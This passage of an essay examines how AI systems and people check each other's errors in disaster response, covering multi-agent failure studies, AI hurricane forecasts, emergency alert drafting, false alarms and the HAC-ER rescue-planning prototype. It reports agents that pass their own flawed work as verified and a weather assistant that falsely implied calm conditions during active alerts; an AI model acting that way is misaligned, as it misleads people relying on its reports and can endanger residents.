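People can be part of such a chain too, like the analyst who passed on a chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship. An error can get through even if nobody is careless, because each person may reasonably assume that checking the original source was the previous person's job.

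### What goes wrong in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known classification of failures in teams of language-model agents. The paper covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks and sorts the failures into 14 types in three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent keeps repeating a step it has already done |
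| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent doesn't pass on information that another needs |
| Checking the work | 24% | An agent approves a wrong result |

The shares apply to these seven frameworks and may not hold elsewhere. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failures it collected from the software site GitHub were of kinds that have no counterpart in the classification. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise when agents work for different people and hold private information, as the agents of two emergency services might.

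Researchers at IBM and some of Cemri's team later applied the classification to newer models. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) covers 310 runs in which an agent diagnosed faults in computer systems. Failed runs of Gemini-3-Flash, the most successful of the three models tested, contained an average of 2.6 types of failure, compared with 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, the least successful. In GPT-OSS-120B's runs, a small reasoning error often led to a series of others. Each run used a single agent, so the results show that errors can build up within one agent's work as well as between agents.

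For all three models, the best predictor of failure was incorrect verification, in which the agent checks its work badly and passes it. This also occurred in successful runs, because a bad check does no harm if the work is right. Sebin and colleagues recommend not letting an agent declare success without outside evidence, such as a cleared alarm.

### When redundancy works

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also found that outside evidence helped more than extra agents. In the debates it studied, several language models answered a question, read each other's answers and tried again. On questions that required facts from several documents, letting the agents look up information cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The larger teams made fewer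 reasoning mistakes but suppressed correct minority answers more often.

Mistakes were nearly as common in successful debates. Of 500 such debates, 91% contained at least one. Successful teams recovered from their errors, while failed teams tended to stick with a mistaken view of the problem. Teams built on a single model had more trouble recovering than mixed teams, which fits the idea that copies of the same model share blind spots. Mixed teams, however, communicated less well. Pitre and colleagues used fairly small models, and stronger ones may debate better.

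Redundancy can work very well, as it did for Cymek's pairs of inspectors and for the mixed groups of doctors and AI systems that outperformed either alone. It works best when the checkers have different information or make different mistakes, and when they reach their own answers before comparing them.

A checker who brings this kind of independence can be surprisingly bad at the job and still be worth having. In the earlier example, two good checkers with a correlation of one half let 5.5% of errors through. Replace one of them with an independent checker who misses 30% of errors, and only 3% get through. She could miss as many as 55% before the pair did worse than the original two. A junior analyst with a recent satellite photograph may therefore add more than a second expert with the same old database. (This counts only missed errors, and a poor checker may also raise many false alarms.)

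### Measuring independence

An organisation can estimate r by planting known errors and having both checkers look for them without seeing each other's results. If each misses a share p and both miss a share q, then

r = (q − p²) / [p(1 − p)].

Suppose two checkers each miss 100 of the same 1,000 planted errors. About 10 joint misses would suggest that their misses are independent, while 55 would mean a correlation (r) of 0.5. The same calculation, adjusted for inspectors with different miss rates, gives a correlation of roughly 0.07 for the pairs without shared marks in Cymek's experiment. This low correlation explains why those pairs did so much better than individuals.

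Even if no planted error gets past both checkers, the organisation needs to plant about 300 to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such errors would get past both.

When people record an answer before seeing a machine's advice, researchers can also measure how many of the machine's errors they adopt. Liu compares people's accuracy before and after they see the advice, using only cases in which the AI is wrong.

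*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how each agent in a team of AI agents responds to errors in what it receives, and uses this to predict how errors will spread through the team. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual spread, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. An engineer could use such predictions to decide where in a chain of agents to put a check.

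All these measurements depend on which errors the test includes. Planted typing mistakes can show whether two analysts read carefully, but not whether they both trust a database seven years out of date. Checkers who look independent on ordinary errors may fail together when something they both depend on fails. Finding these dependencies means tracing where each checker gets its data, software, power and network connection. This requires no statistics, and at the FAA it would have shown that the main system and the backup used the same network.

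## Forecasting disasters and warning the public

A public warning involves six steps. Instruments or people observe a hazard, forecasters estimate what it will do, an official decides whether to warn, somebody writes the message, a network sends it, and the public responds. Each step builds on the one before, as in the chain of agents that wrote financial reports, but here the last step is carried out by members of the public who have a few seconds to look at a phone.

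### Spotting the hazard

Mountaintop cameras across California feed images to a program that detects smoke. When it flags an image, fire service staff check the picture and decide whether to send a crew. TIME reported in 2023 that in its first two months the program spotted 77 fires before anyone called 911. To judge the program, a fire service also needs to know how many fires it misses and how often it mistakes fog or dust for smoke.

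Dewangan and colleagues (2022) tested SmokeyNet, a program that detects wildfire smoke, on archived images from fixed cameras in southern California. It flagged about 76% of the images that contained smoke, and about one flag in ten was false. The share of false flags would be higher in normal use, because roughly half of the test images contained smoke and hardly any images from a working camera do. The results imply that SmokeyNet flagged nearly 9% of the images without smoke. At that rate, a camera that takes one picture a minute would raise about 120 false flags a day. Operators can reduce this number by waiting for smoke in several pictures in a row, but this delays the alarm.

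Google's earthquake alerts, which use the motion sensors in Android phones, have a longer record in real use. In a 2025 paper in Science, the system's developers reported alerts for 1,279 events up to March 2024. Three were false, two caused by thunderstorms and one by a mass notification that made many phones vibrate. But when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey in February 2023, the system badly underestimated it and sent its most urgent alert to only 469 people, although about ten million were close enough to need it. Counting events doesn't distinguish this failure from missing a tremor that did no damage.

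*How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) describes forecasts of river floods up to seven days ahead in about 150 countries, and of urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead. These are Google's own claims about coverage and lead time. A mayor also needs to know how often the forecasts for her own river miss floods or raise false alarms. A model that works in one river basin may fail in another with different hydrology or fewer sensors, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (SAPEA, 2025), a review prepared for the European Commission by a network of European academies.

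Even a good model needs someone to keep checking it against conditions on the ground. Pak and Mostafavi (2025), in *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience*, argue that real disasters often diverge from the forecast, so agencies that rely on forecasts alone will have blind spots. Software can help with this checking. Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a system that sorts disaster and weather reports so that emergency staff can find the relevant ones quickly. The risk is that it puts an unusual report, such as one about a levee or a gauge, in a category that nobody checks.

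### Forecasting the 2026 hurricanes

Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026. Conventional models, which solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, had first predicted that it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. An AI model from Google DeepMind, which learns patterns from past weather, predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

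Human specialists at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) write America's official hurricane forecasts, and the center has used AI models since June 2025. The table compares DeepMind's model with the official forecasts.

| What they forecast | Storms compared | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 up to 6 September | DeepMind, with errors up to 30% smaller at five days |
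| Strength | Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 up to 6 September | About equal |
| Strength | Isaias, October 2026 | Official forecast |
| Track, 12 to 72 hours ahead | Atlantic, 2025 | DeepMind, slightly |
| Rapid strengthening | Atlantic and eastern Pacific, 2025 | Official forecast |

The 2026 season figures come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, as reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The 2025 results come from the NHC's own evaluation, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, the official five-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed by an average of 162 nautical miles. A 30% improvement would reduce that error by about 50 nautical miles, or 90 kilometres, which could change whether a city needs to evacuate.

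This is thin evidence for judging the 2026 Atlantic season. Franklin's figures pool the Atlantic with the Pacific and stop a month before Isaias. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic produced ten named storms but only one hurricane, compared with an average of seven. One well-forecast hurricane can't show much by itself, though it is consistent with the results from the year before and from the busy Pacific.

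Google DeepMind also claims that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones (Google DeepMind, 2026), and the outside results suggest the same. In *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center*, the company claims that its forecast of Hurricane Melissa in 2025 let Jamaican officials organise evacuations effectively. That is harder to check, because the NHC was using several models and nobody knows what Jamaica would have done with a slightly worse forecast.

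The specialists blend the models that seem to suit each storm. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that algorithms don't use live aircraft and satellite data to assess a storm's structure (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, eNCA, 2026). The specialists also adjust their forecasts gradually, giving up some accuracy for consistency. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecast track jumped about while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

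Caution can also make the official forecast lag behind AI models. On 7 October, two days before Isaias made landfall, the NHC moved its forecast track east but kept it west of DeepMind's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026).

Vaccaro and colleagues found in experiments that when AI is better than people at a task, people working with the AI tend to do worse than the AI alone. Forecasts of hurricane tracks now seem to follow that pattern. The official forecast, which combines human judgment with several models, including DeepMind's, is less accurate than DeepMind's model alone. People still improve forecasts of rapid strengthening, so it would make sense for specialists to depart from the best model's track less often and concentrate on intensity. But a county can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours, so a specialist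 who keeps the track steady between updates may make the forecast more useful, even if it becomes slightly less accurate.

Blending also gives less protection than one might expect from the number of models. Brown pointed out that the AI models were trained on a baseline produced with physics-based models, so the two kinds may share some mistakes. AI models also vary in quality. Local 10 reports that the European weather centre's AI model had been worse at forecasting intensity than a simple average of past storms would have been. In August the centre introduced a correction for part of the system.

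### How sure is sure enough?

In the United States, state and local officials usually decide whether to evacuate. Besides the forecast, they have to consider how long the roads take to clear and who can't drive. In the talk *What the Models Do and What they Don’t Do*, Cangialosi showed DeepMind's forecast for Hurricane Melissa and asked whether it was enough information to make decisions from.

Let C be the cost of evacuating a town, and L the loss that an evacuation prevents if the flood comes. If the chance of a flood is p, evacuating is worthwhile when p × L > C, or

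p > C/L.

If a flood that catches people at home is ten times as bad as an evacuation, the town should evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. Most of its evacuations may then turn out to be unnecessary.

Suppose a river has 280 risky nights over many years. The forecast chance of a flood is 5% on 200 nights, 20% on 50 nights, 50% on 20 nights, and 90% on 10 nights. Floods occur at the forecast rates, so there are 39 in total.

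| Warn when the chance is at least | Floods warned of | Floods missed | False alarms | Share of floods detected | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 30 | 1 | 23% | 10% |
| 50% | 19 | 20 | 11 | 49% | 37% |
| 20% | 29 | 10 | 51 | 74% | 64% |
| 5% | 39 | 0 | 241 | 100% | 86% |

Forecasters call the last two columns the probability of detection and the false alarm ratio. With a given forecast, an official can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. A better forecast can reduce both because it gives more nights a probability near 0% or 100%.

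The formula assumes that people obey every warning equally, but they may obey less often when more warnings are false. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% raises the number of floods with a warning from 19 to 29. If compliance falls by more than about a third, however, fewer people will escape in total, and the town will have had 40 more false alarms.

The effect of false alarms varies. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different records of false warnings, and estimated that a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. The dam-failure siren in Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, has gone off by mistake so often that one resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real, a delay that could kill her if the dam had broken.

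But *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning* (2026) found that people remained largely willing to follow earthquake warnings after a needless alert, although they tolerated false earthquake alerts less than false missile alerts. *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (2026) found that people trusted a phone earthquake alert system more when an alert arrived before the shaking, and lost confidence in it when an alert arrived late or made no sound. An agency that raises its alert threshold to avoid the reputational harm of false alarms may therefore lose trust by warning too late.

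### Who writes the alert

A county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic showing where Isaias might threaten the coast with a "sting jet" of high winds. He wanted people to take the risk seriously, and a chatbot made the graphic he asked for, but it was wrong. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, described the incident to Bittle (2026) in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*.

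Bittle reports that most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think its use is already widespread. This is probably the worst combination, because staff who use a tool without permission are unlikely to ask a colleague to check its output.

Emergency managers turn to generative AI because people write bad alerts. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, gives an example about a chemical leak that tells everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols", which means that people in the danger zone should stay indoors. One of the three runs a company that builds AI tools for emergency managers. Jeannette Sutton, who researches alerts, says that managers often have to type into a blank box with no guidance. Creative Good's *Disaster alerts reveal a better way to design tech* reproduces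 her list of what to include: the source, the hazard, the location, the consequences, what to do, and the time.

Experiments support at least part of that list. *The impact of hazard naming in wireless emergency alerts* tested messages on 579 residents of Sacramento and found that people understood an alert better when it named the hazard. A drafter can do this without AI. *The Warning Lexicon* supplies ready-made statements about each hazard's effects and what people should do, so a manager can assemble a message quickly. A language model should be much safer if it fills in statements like these from an official forecast, leaving a visible blank wherever the forecast lacks the information, than if it composes freely. The chatbot in Alabama had to supply the meteorology as well as the presentation.

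Researchers have only begun to test whether people trust AI-written alerts. *To run or not to run* describes an experiment in which 420 people in a disaster-prone community see a simulated hurricane alert from either an AI or a person, with or without a mistake. A team at the University of Texas built a multilingual emergency chatbot with the city of Austin, and Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* suggests that residents might trust it more than a human. But Atkinson, one of the researchers, said that trust in AI "is not uniform across populations". A simulated feed or a survey can measure trust, but it can't show who would leave home in a real emergency.

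Any comparison with human-written alerts should account for how few people obey them. *Wireless Emergency Alert messages* describes simulations of a shooting and an explosion on a college campus in which only about one in five recipients took immediate protective action.

### Two false alarms

Even a well-worded alert can arrive late or not at all. The Alerting Authority's *Do Alerts Really Work?* reports that 91% of Americans received the message in a national test of phone alerts, and that people in rural areas were less likely to get it. A real disaster can also destroy the network. Rolling Stone's *Inside the Unregulated Patchwork* says that during the 2018 Camp Fire, which burned the Californian town of Paradise, the chain of command delayed some alerts and the fire took out power lines.

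Warning systems can also send false alarms. On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. According to a report by the FCC, the American communications regulator, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill by playing a recording that included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer on duty believed that the attack was real, selected the live alert and confirmed it. The system didn't require a second person to approve the alert. The correction took 38 minutes to reach phones, partly because the agency had no message ready for a false alarm.

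An AI drafter would have made no difference to the first message, which was clear and had been written in advance. An AI checker that received only the recording would have had the same problem as the officer. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) reports that an AI assistant for severe weather, when tested, took in the weather service's test messages as real alerts. A checker with its own link to the military command that tracks missiles could have stopped the alert, but a colleague could also have done so by telephoning the command.

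A drafter could have helped with the correction, since it can write one in seconds. But staff also contacted federal officials to confirm that they could send a correction through the alert system, and a drafter can't give them that authority. The content of the correction matters too. *Are we safe yet* reports that agencies rarely send follow-up messages, and that when they do, they often announce only that the alert has been "canceled", without saying that the danger is over or what people can now do.

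On 9 January 2025 nearly ten million people in Los Angeles County received an evacuation warning meant for those near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge. A report from the office of Congressman Robert Garcia found that staff had drawn the correct area. But the area failed to reach the federal system that distributes alerts, probably because of a network fault, and the warning went to the whole county. It referred to "your area" without naming the fire or a place. A correction followed about 20 minutes later.

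A drafter that had to fill in the location would probably have removed one of these weaknesses, because somebody in Long Beach who read "Kenneth Fire, near Calabasas" would have known that the alert did not apply to them. An AI checker that read the draft would have missed the main fault, because the draft was correct and the error occurred afterwards. The check has to be run on what the system is about to transmit. A simple rule would be enough, such as holding any alert whose audience is more than ten times the population of the area that staff drew.

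Any rule that holds alerts also delays some real warnings. Less than two days before the false alert, the Eaton Fire had spread into western Altadena, in the same county. About nine hours after the fire began, officials ordered residents there to leave, and nearly all of the people it killed were in that part of town. Requiring a committee to approve every alert would have delayed that order further, but holding only absurdly large alerts would not have.

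### What people do with a warning

People rarely act on a first warning alone. *e112* (2026) summarises research finding that they look for confirmation from other channels and from people they know. An agency therefore needs to repeat the same clear message in several places. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) cites decades of findings that warnings don't ensure that people protect themselves, and that specific, credible messages are more effective.

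Those other channels now include AI. When tsunami alerts reached phones around the Pacific in July 2025, AI-generated videos of giant waves spread within minutes, and many drew millions of views before moderators responded (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*).

A chatbot can also do harm by sounding calm during dangerous weather. Fadurudeen replayed 69 cases in which the American weather service had an alert in force, each time asking an assistant built on Anthropic's model Claude for guidance. Without access to the alerts, the assistant gave false reassurance in 26 cases (38%). It implied that conditions were calm, though it never denied that there was an alert. Telling it to disclose that it couldn't see alerts didn't reduce the false reassurance, which occurred in 31 cases. With access to the alerts, it gave no false reassurance.

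However, access to the alerts also led to false alarms. With the alerts and a neutral instruction, the assistant raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases where no alert was in force. More careful instructions reduced this to zero. One person labelled all the responses and the test covered only one model, so the percentages may not carry over to other assistants. Still, if a resident gets a vague alert and asks a chatbot without live data whether to worry, there is a fair chance it will tell her not to. An automatic scoring method missed 53 of the 57 false reassurances, which suggests that a company relying on such a method could overlook the problem.

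### What the European review would leave to people

SAPEA concludes that AI excels at standardised tasks with plenty of data, which are typical of frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. Its examples are environmental monitoring, early warning, assessing damage from satellite images and processing social media. It finds AI not yet well suited to interpreting highly varied contexts, handling situations that are new or lack training data, or making moral choices or trade-offs.

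The working group wrote the review in under six months and set out principles instead of rating particular products. The review's statement that AI must support humans is a declared starting position rather than a finding. Its policy options include adding AI to crisis training, developing benchmarks, and clarifying who is legally responsible when agencies work across borders or with companies.

Nobody has experience of a truly new disaster, so when software lacks data, a person's guess may be no better. The stronger reason for leaving a decision to people is that they can often see the scene and ask questions. They also need to be able to carry on without the software. Kates and Martuscello, in *Keeping humans in the loop*, want emergency managers to keep practising manual methods, partly because many of the strongest AI systems depend on a network connection that a disaster may cut.

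The moral reason is stronger. An evacuation order costs some people a day's wages and puts frail hospital patients at risk in order to save others. C/L, the ratio that determines when to warn, reflects a judgement about those harms that weather data can't supply. But people needn't make that judgement afresh in each emergency. An earthquake alert has to go out within seconds, too quickly for anyone to approve it, so officials must decide beforehand how strong the expected shaking has to be to trigger an alert on every phone. For a hurricane, they have days to decide and can revise their decision as the storm changes.

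## Search, rescue and relief with mixed teams

After a disaster, a rescue service has to decide which of thousands of reports to believe and where to send its few crews, and revise those decisions when new reports contradict old ones. In 2014 the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings and colleagues proposed that people and software share this work in a "human-agent collective", which has four features. Control shifts between people and software, so a drone may search a district by itself and then come under a person's direct command when it finds something. Teams form for one job and break up afterwards. Incentives encourage people to contribute useful information. A shared record shows where each piece of information came from and which decisions depend on it.

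ORCHID, a five-year British research programme, tried to build collectives of people and artificial agents. Orchid Project's *Disaster response* describes how they might be used in an imagined London flood, in which explosions breach the Thames Barrier, overloaded mobile networks fail, and phones, cameras and drones supply conflicting reports. It also suggests that limiting the information given to selected groups of citizens might prevent traffic jams, but this would be a dangerous habit for an agency that needs people to believe its warnings.

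### From report to rescue

Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2016), in *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives*, describe the prototype that came out of ORCHID, which they named HAC-ER (pronounced "hacker"). It works in steps:

1. The public and relief agencies send in reports, and volunteers label each one, for example as a collapsed building.
2. Software combines the labels into a map of where emergencies are likely, and a second map of where it is uncertain.
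3. Drones fly to the likeliest places, and their operators mark what the cameras show.
4. A planning agent proposes which responders should go to which target.
5. An officer at headquarters approves, edits or discards each proposal.
6. The responders accept or refuse on their phones.
7. After a refusal, the agent or the officer draws up a new assignment.

In step 2, the software has to work out how far to trust each source. It estimates how often a given label from that source appears where there is an emergency and where there isn't. Suppose that one street in ten has an emergency, and that anonymous reports of a collapsed building are three times as common on those streets as on the others. One report raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Three independent reports raise it to 75%. But if two of the three people just repeated what the first had posted, the right answer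 is still 25%. (These numbers are invented.)

The software also fills gaps on the map by assuming that neighbouring places suffer similar damage. Ramchurn and colleagues tested this on reports from the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. Using about two-thirds of the labelled locations, the software produced probabilities within 0.1 of those a standard method produced using all of them. It can therefore produce a similar map from fewer reports, but the test couldn't establish whether the map was accurate because there was no independent record of where the emergencies had been.

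The drones divide their targets by exchanging messages about which drone is best placed for each one. If an operator assigns a drone by hand, the others adjust their own assignments to fit. In a laboratory study, operators with this help did better than operators who assigned every drone themselves, especially after some drones had dropped out. Some operators relied on the help too much.

Human responders, unlike drones, can refuse the tasks they are given. Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues (2015) point out in *Agile planning for real-world disaster response* that a planner can't account for everything about the people or the place, so people will reject some of its plans. They add that simply replanning after each refusal is inefficient. HAC-ER's planner therefore accounts for refusals in advance. It first computes the best plan assuming everyone accepts, then computes what to propose after each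 possible refusal.

This can change which plan it should propose first. Let V be the value of a plan if the crew accepts it, q the chance that they do, B the value of the backup plan and c the cost of the delay. Proposing the plan is then worth

q·V + (1 − q)(B − c).

Suppose B is 7 and c is 2. A plan worth 10 that crews accept 40% of the time scores 7.0, while a plan worth 8 that they accept 90% of the time scores 7.7, so the planner should propose the second. Someone trapped where crews are reluctant to go is therefore less likely to be assigned a crew at all, unless an officer notices and intervenes.

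### What happened when people refused

The ORCHID researchers tested their planners in AtomicOrchid, a game in which players run around a real place to respond to virtual emergencies. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2016) compared teams with and without a planning agent. Commanders who could ask the agent for plans took on a more supervisory role, and their teams completed more tasks. The researchers warned that this flexibility could lead to poor performance if left unchecked.

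The HAC-ER team then ran four trials on a university campus, two with each of the system's two versions. In each trial, two people staffed a headquarters and eight played medics, firefighters, soldiers and transporters. They had 30 minutes to deal with 20 targets in an area 400 metres square while a virtual radioactive cloud spread. Most of the 40 participants were students, and each received £15.

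In version 1, the planner sent its instructions straight to the responders, and headquarters could only watch and send messages. In version 2, headquarters had to approve each assignment.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to responders | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |

The numbers don't clearly support the link Ramchurn and colleagues draw between the improvement and putting a person in the loop. In version 2, headquarters had already discarded some assignments before the responders saw them. Of all 50 assignments that the planner and headquarters drew up, the responders accepted 60% and completed 56%. The difference in targets completed is smaller still. The version 1 teams completed 23 of their 40, including two that the planner had never assigned, and the version 2 teams completed at least 28.

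The researchers also changed more than one thing. Version 2 had the planner that anticipates refusals, and it showed assignments on a map instead of only in text. In pilot runs that kept version 1's arrangement and changed only the planner, players refused eight times with the old planner and never with the new one. Better planning may therefore explain much of the fall in refusals. There were only four sessions, and the statistical test treated 90 assignments as independent, although the same few players answered many of them.

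People worked around the plan in both versions. In version 1, responders completed six assigned tasks that they had never properly accepted, as well as the two that nobody had assigned. They seem to have treated the planner's instructions as suggestions. In an earlier trial, responders had ignored instructions because they were tired, preferred another task or wanted to stay with particular team-mates, and the planner had no information about any of these reasons. In version 2, headquarters contacted responders by chat to cancel five tasks and override five others.

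Responders refused only one assignment in version 2 and left eight unanswered. A low refusal rate isn't necessarily good, though. After each refusal, HAC-ER's phone app displayed a reminder of the deadline and "are you sure?", which the designers included to discourage refusals. In a real flood, a crew may refuse because the bridge is gone, and headquarters needs to know that. The app would be more useful to headquarters if it prompted crews for the reason.

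HAC-ER is better at getting a bad order withdrawn. Its record links each decision to the reports behind it. If a drone operator marks a damaged building and later realises that it is a water source, software traces the decisions based on that report and alerts the commander who approved a mission there. In tests, these alerts arrived within a minute. But the record covers only connected systems, so it would have missed the analysts' 2019 note about Minab, which was stored in a separate database.

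### A review and a contest

Most research in this field still takes place outside real disasters. In *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, Domfeh and Dancy (2025) reviewed 51 studies and sorted them into four groups: decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. They found that many systems had been tested only in narrow settings with one type of disaster, and they called for real deployments and long-term studies. Their evidence is uneven because some of the studies they describe are conceptual models with no measured results, although they set out to exclude purely theoretical work.

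In one experiment in the review, participants disagreed with an AI's wrong prediction 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to consider it, and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. An officer who approves HAC-ER's assignments quickly may therefore not catch many mistakes.

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) compared a program with people on five successive judgements. The first three were whether a social media post with pictures was informative, what kind of need it showed and how severe the damage was. The last two were to judge damage from a satellite image and from a drone image. Image and text models scored the options at each step, and a second program, trained with rewards and penalties, chose one.

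| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Program trained with rewards and penalties | 88% |
| Always taking the models' highest-scoring option | 82% |
| 61 people with experience of disasters | 63% |

The people were 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and only 12 "stakeholders" involved in disaster management, and the three groups scored about the same. They worked on a website without seeing the models' scores. The experiment didn't test a person and the program together, so it can't show whether a person would have improved or worsened the program's results.

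The scoring also favoured the program. An answer was "correct" if it matched the label in the dataset, after the researchers had merged some categories. They counted minor damage, such as a few missing tiles, as "major damage" in satellite images and "no damage" in drone images, so volunteers had to give opposite answers for the same damage. The models had learned these conventions from thousands of examples, while the volunteers had a short tutorial. Some of the reported figures also conflict. The paper reports that the program got every step right in 96% of scenarios, which is impossible if it was right in only 88% of its decisions.

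### Counting damaged buildings from the air

In that experiment, the satellite model found 99% of the damaged areas. The drone model found only 47% of the destroyed buildings, and more than a quarter of its "destroyed" labels were wrong. The satellite result looks too good to rely on. Dcruz and colleagues note that specialised models average only about 0.71 out of 1 on the same collection of images when they have to distinguish four grades of damage, a distinction an agency might want when choosing where to send engineers. They add that models trained on these images rarely transfer well to regions that the collection under-represents.

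In 2024, Thomas Manzini, Robin Murphy and colleagues at Texas A&M University used an AI system to assess building damage from drone images during the responses to Hurricanes Debby and Helene. The system assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. This speed is valuable because drone teams at recent disasters had been collecting more images each day than experts on the scene could look through, but it does not show how many of the assessments were right.

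Accuracy is hard to define or measure here. In a separate audit, Manzini and colleagues compared damage labels from satellite and drone images of the same 15,814 buildings after three earlier hurricanes. The labels disagreed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels showed less damage overall. A model that reproduced the satellite labels perfectly would therefore be wrong about more than a quarter of the buildings if judged against the drone labels. Such a model could still help an agency decide which district to inspect first, but the agency shouldn't use it to refuse a family's claim for aid unless somebody has visited the house.

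### Swarms and the casualty nobody can see

Each drone in a swarm follows fairly simple local rules, which together produce coordinated behaviour without a central controller. In human-swarm teaming, people set the swarm's goals and interpret what it finds. They don't steer individual drones or watch every camera, so they depend on software to combine, filter and rank the drones' data.

Longo argues that the hardest problems with this arrangement arise at the "joints" between three levels. The interface is what the operator sees and can do. The infrastructure is the organisation around it, with its roles, procedures and logs. The imaginary is the public's and lawmakers' assumptions about what a crisis is and what responses it justifies. A choice at one level tends to become a fixed condition at the next. For example, an alert that a designer made prominent for convenience may end up in the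 training manual as the one operators must respond to.

Longo's main example is remote triage, in which drones help decide which casualties should get help first. One design, the Aerial Remote Triage System, checks whether people can walk, are conscious, have major bleeding and show signs of life. It gives them instructions through one-way audio, so someone who is deaf or doesn't speak the language may not respond and could look unconscious. The design has a separate "violet" category for people who may be dead, because nobody can ethically declare a death from a distance.

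The sensors are still unreliable. In one study that Longo cites, drones measured heart rate with an average error of about 14 beats per minute and got no usable reading in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected the results. Many such tests use healthy volunteers with simulated injuries, whose vital signs are probably easier to measure than those of someone half-buried in rubble.

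Suppose a swarm finds 100 casualties, of whom 20 are critical. Critical casualties are more likely to be trapped or covered in blood, so the swarm fails to get a reading from 12 of them, and from 20 of the other 80. If the software ranks people by how urgent their readings look, the 32 with no reading may go to the bottom of the list. Ten crews that spend five minutes on each casualty would then take 30 minutes to reach this group, which includes most of the critical casualties.

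| | Casualties | Critical | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable reading | 68 | 8 | 12% |
| No usable reading | 32 | 12 | 38% |

In this example, a missing reading is itself a warning sign. If the software put the 32 unreadable casualties straight after the eight whose readings looked critical, the crews would reach all 20 critical casualties within 20 minutes. If an engineer tested the system only on usable readings, it could classify every one correctly and the engineer would never discover the problem. Longo therefore wants tests to count missed people, unusable readings and reversed priorities as well as measure overall accuracy.

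Longo argues that changing the display isn't enough. If the service's procedures record only that an operator approved a category, nobody can later see how uncertain the category was, and the operator is likely to take the blame (see "Who answers for harm"). Crews may also avoid the unreadable cases if their managers judge them by the number of confirmed casualties they reach. The public can come to assume that "visible to the system" means "eligible for rescue". People indoors or under debris, whom the swarm never detected, aren't on the list, so officials who announce that crews have reached every casualty on it may end the search too soon.

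The first part of this argument is well supported, since the sensor failures are on record, but the later parts are predictions. Longo reviewed literature from several fields and doesn't describe a rescue in which a casualty slipped from one level to the next in this way. A better ranking rule would probably also solve more of the problem than the argument suggests. Still, procedures have to give crews time to visit people whose condition is unknown, which an interface designer can't do.

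Operating from a safe distance may not protect the operator from psychological harm. Longo cites research on military drone crews who suffered guilt and distress after watching people closely for long periods. A rescue operator who watches a casualty die on a screen and cannot help may be at similar risk.

### Conditions that a campus trial leaves out

The campus trials relied on working phones. Disaster experts who tried HAC-ER disliked this, and some responders use paper maps, walkie-talkies or satellite phones instead. The drones could in principle keep dividing up targets without a base station, but in the prototype the base station did the heavier calculations. The software also depends on a complete record of decisions. If an officer redirects a crew by radio and nobody enters the change, the software can't warn that crew when the information behind the order turns out to be wrong.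 Designers need to decide beforehand what a swarm should do when it loses contact, and crews need an equivalent rule.

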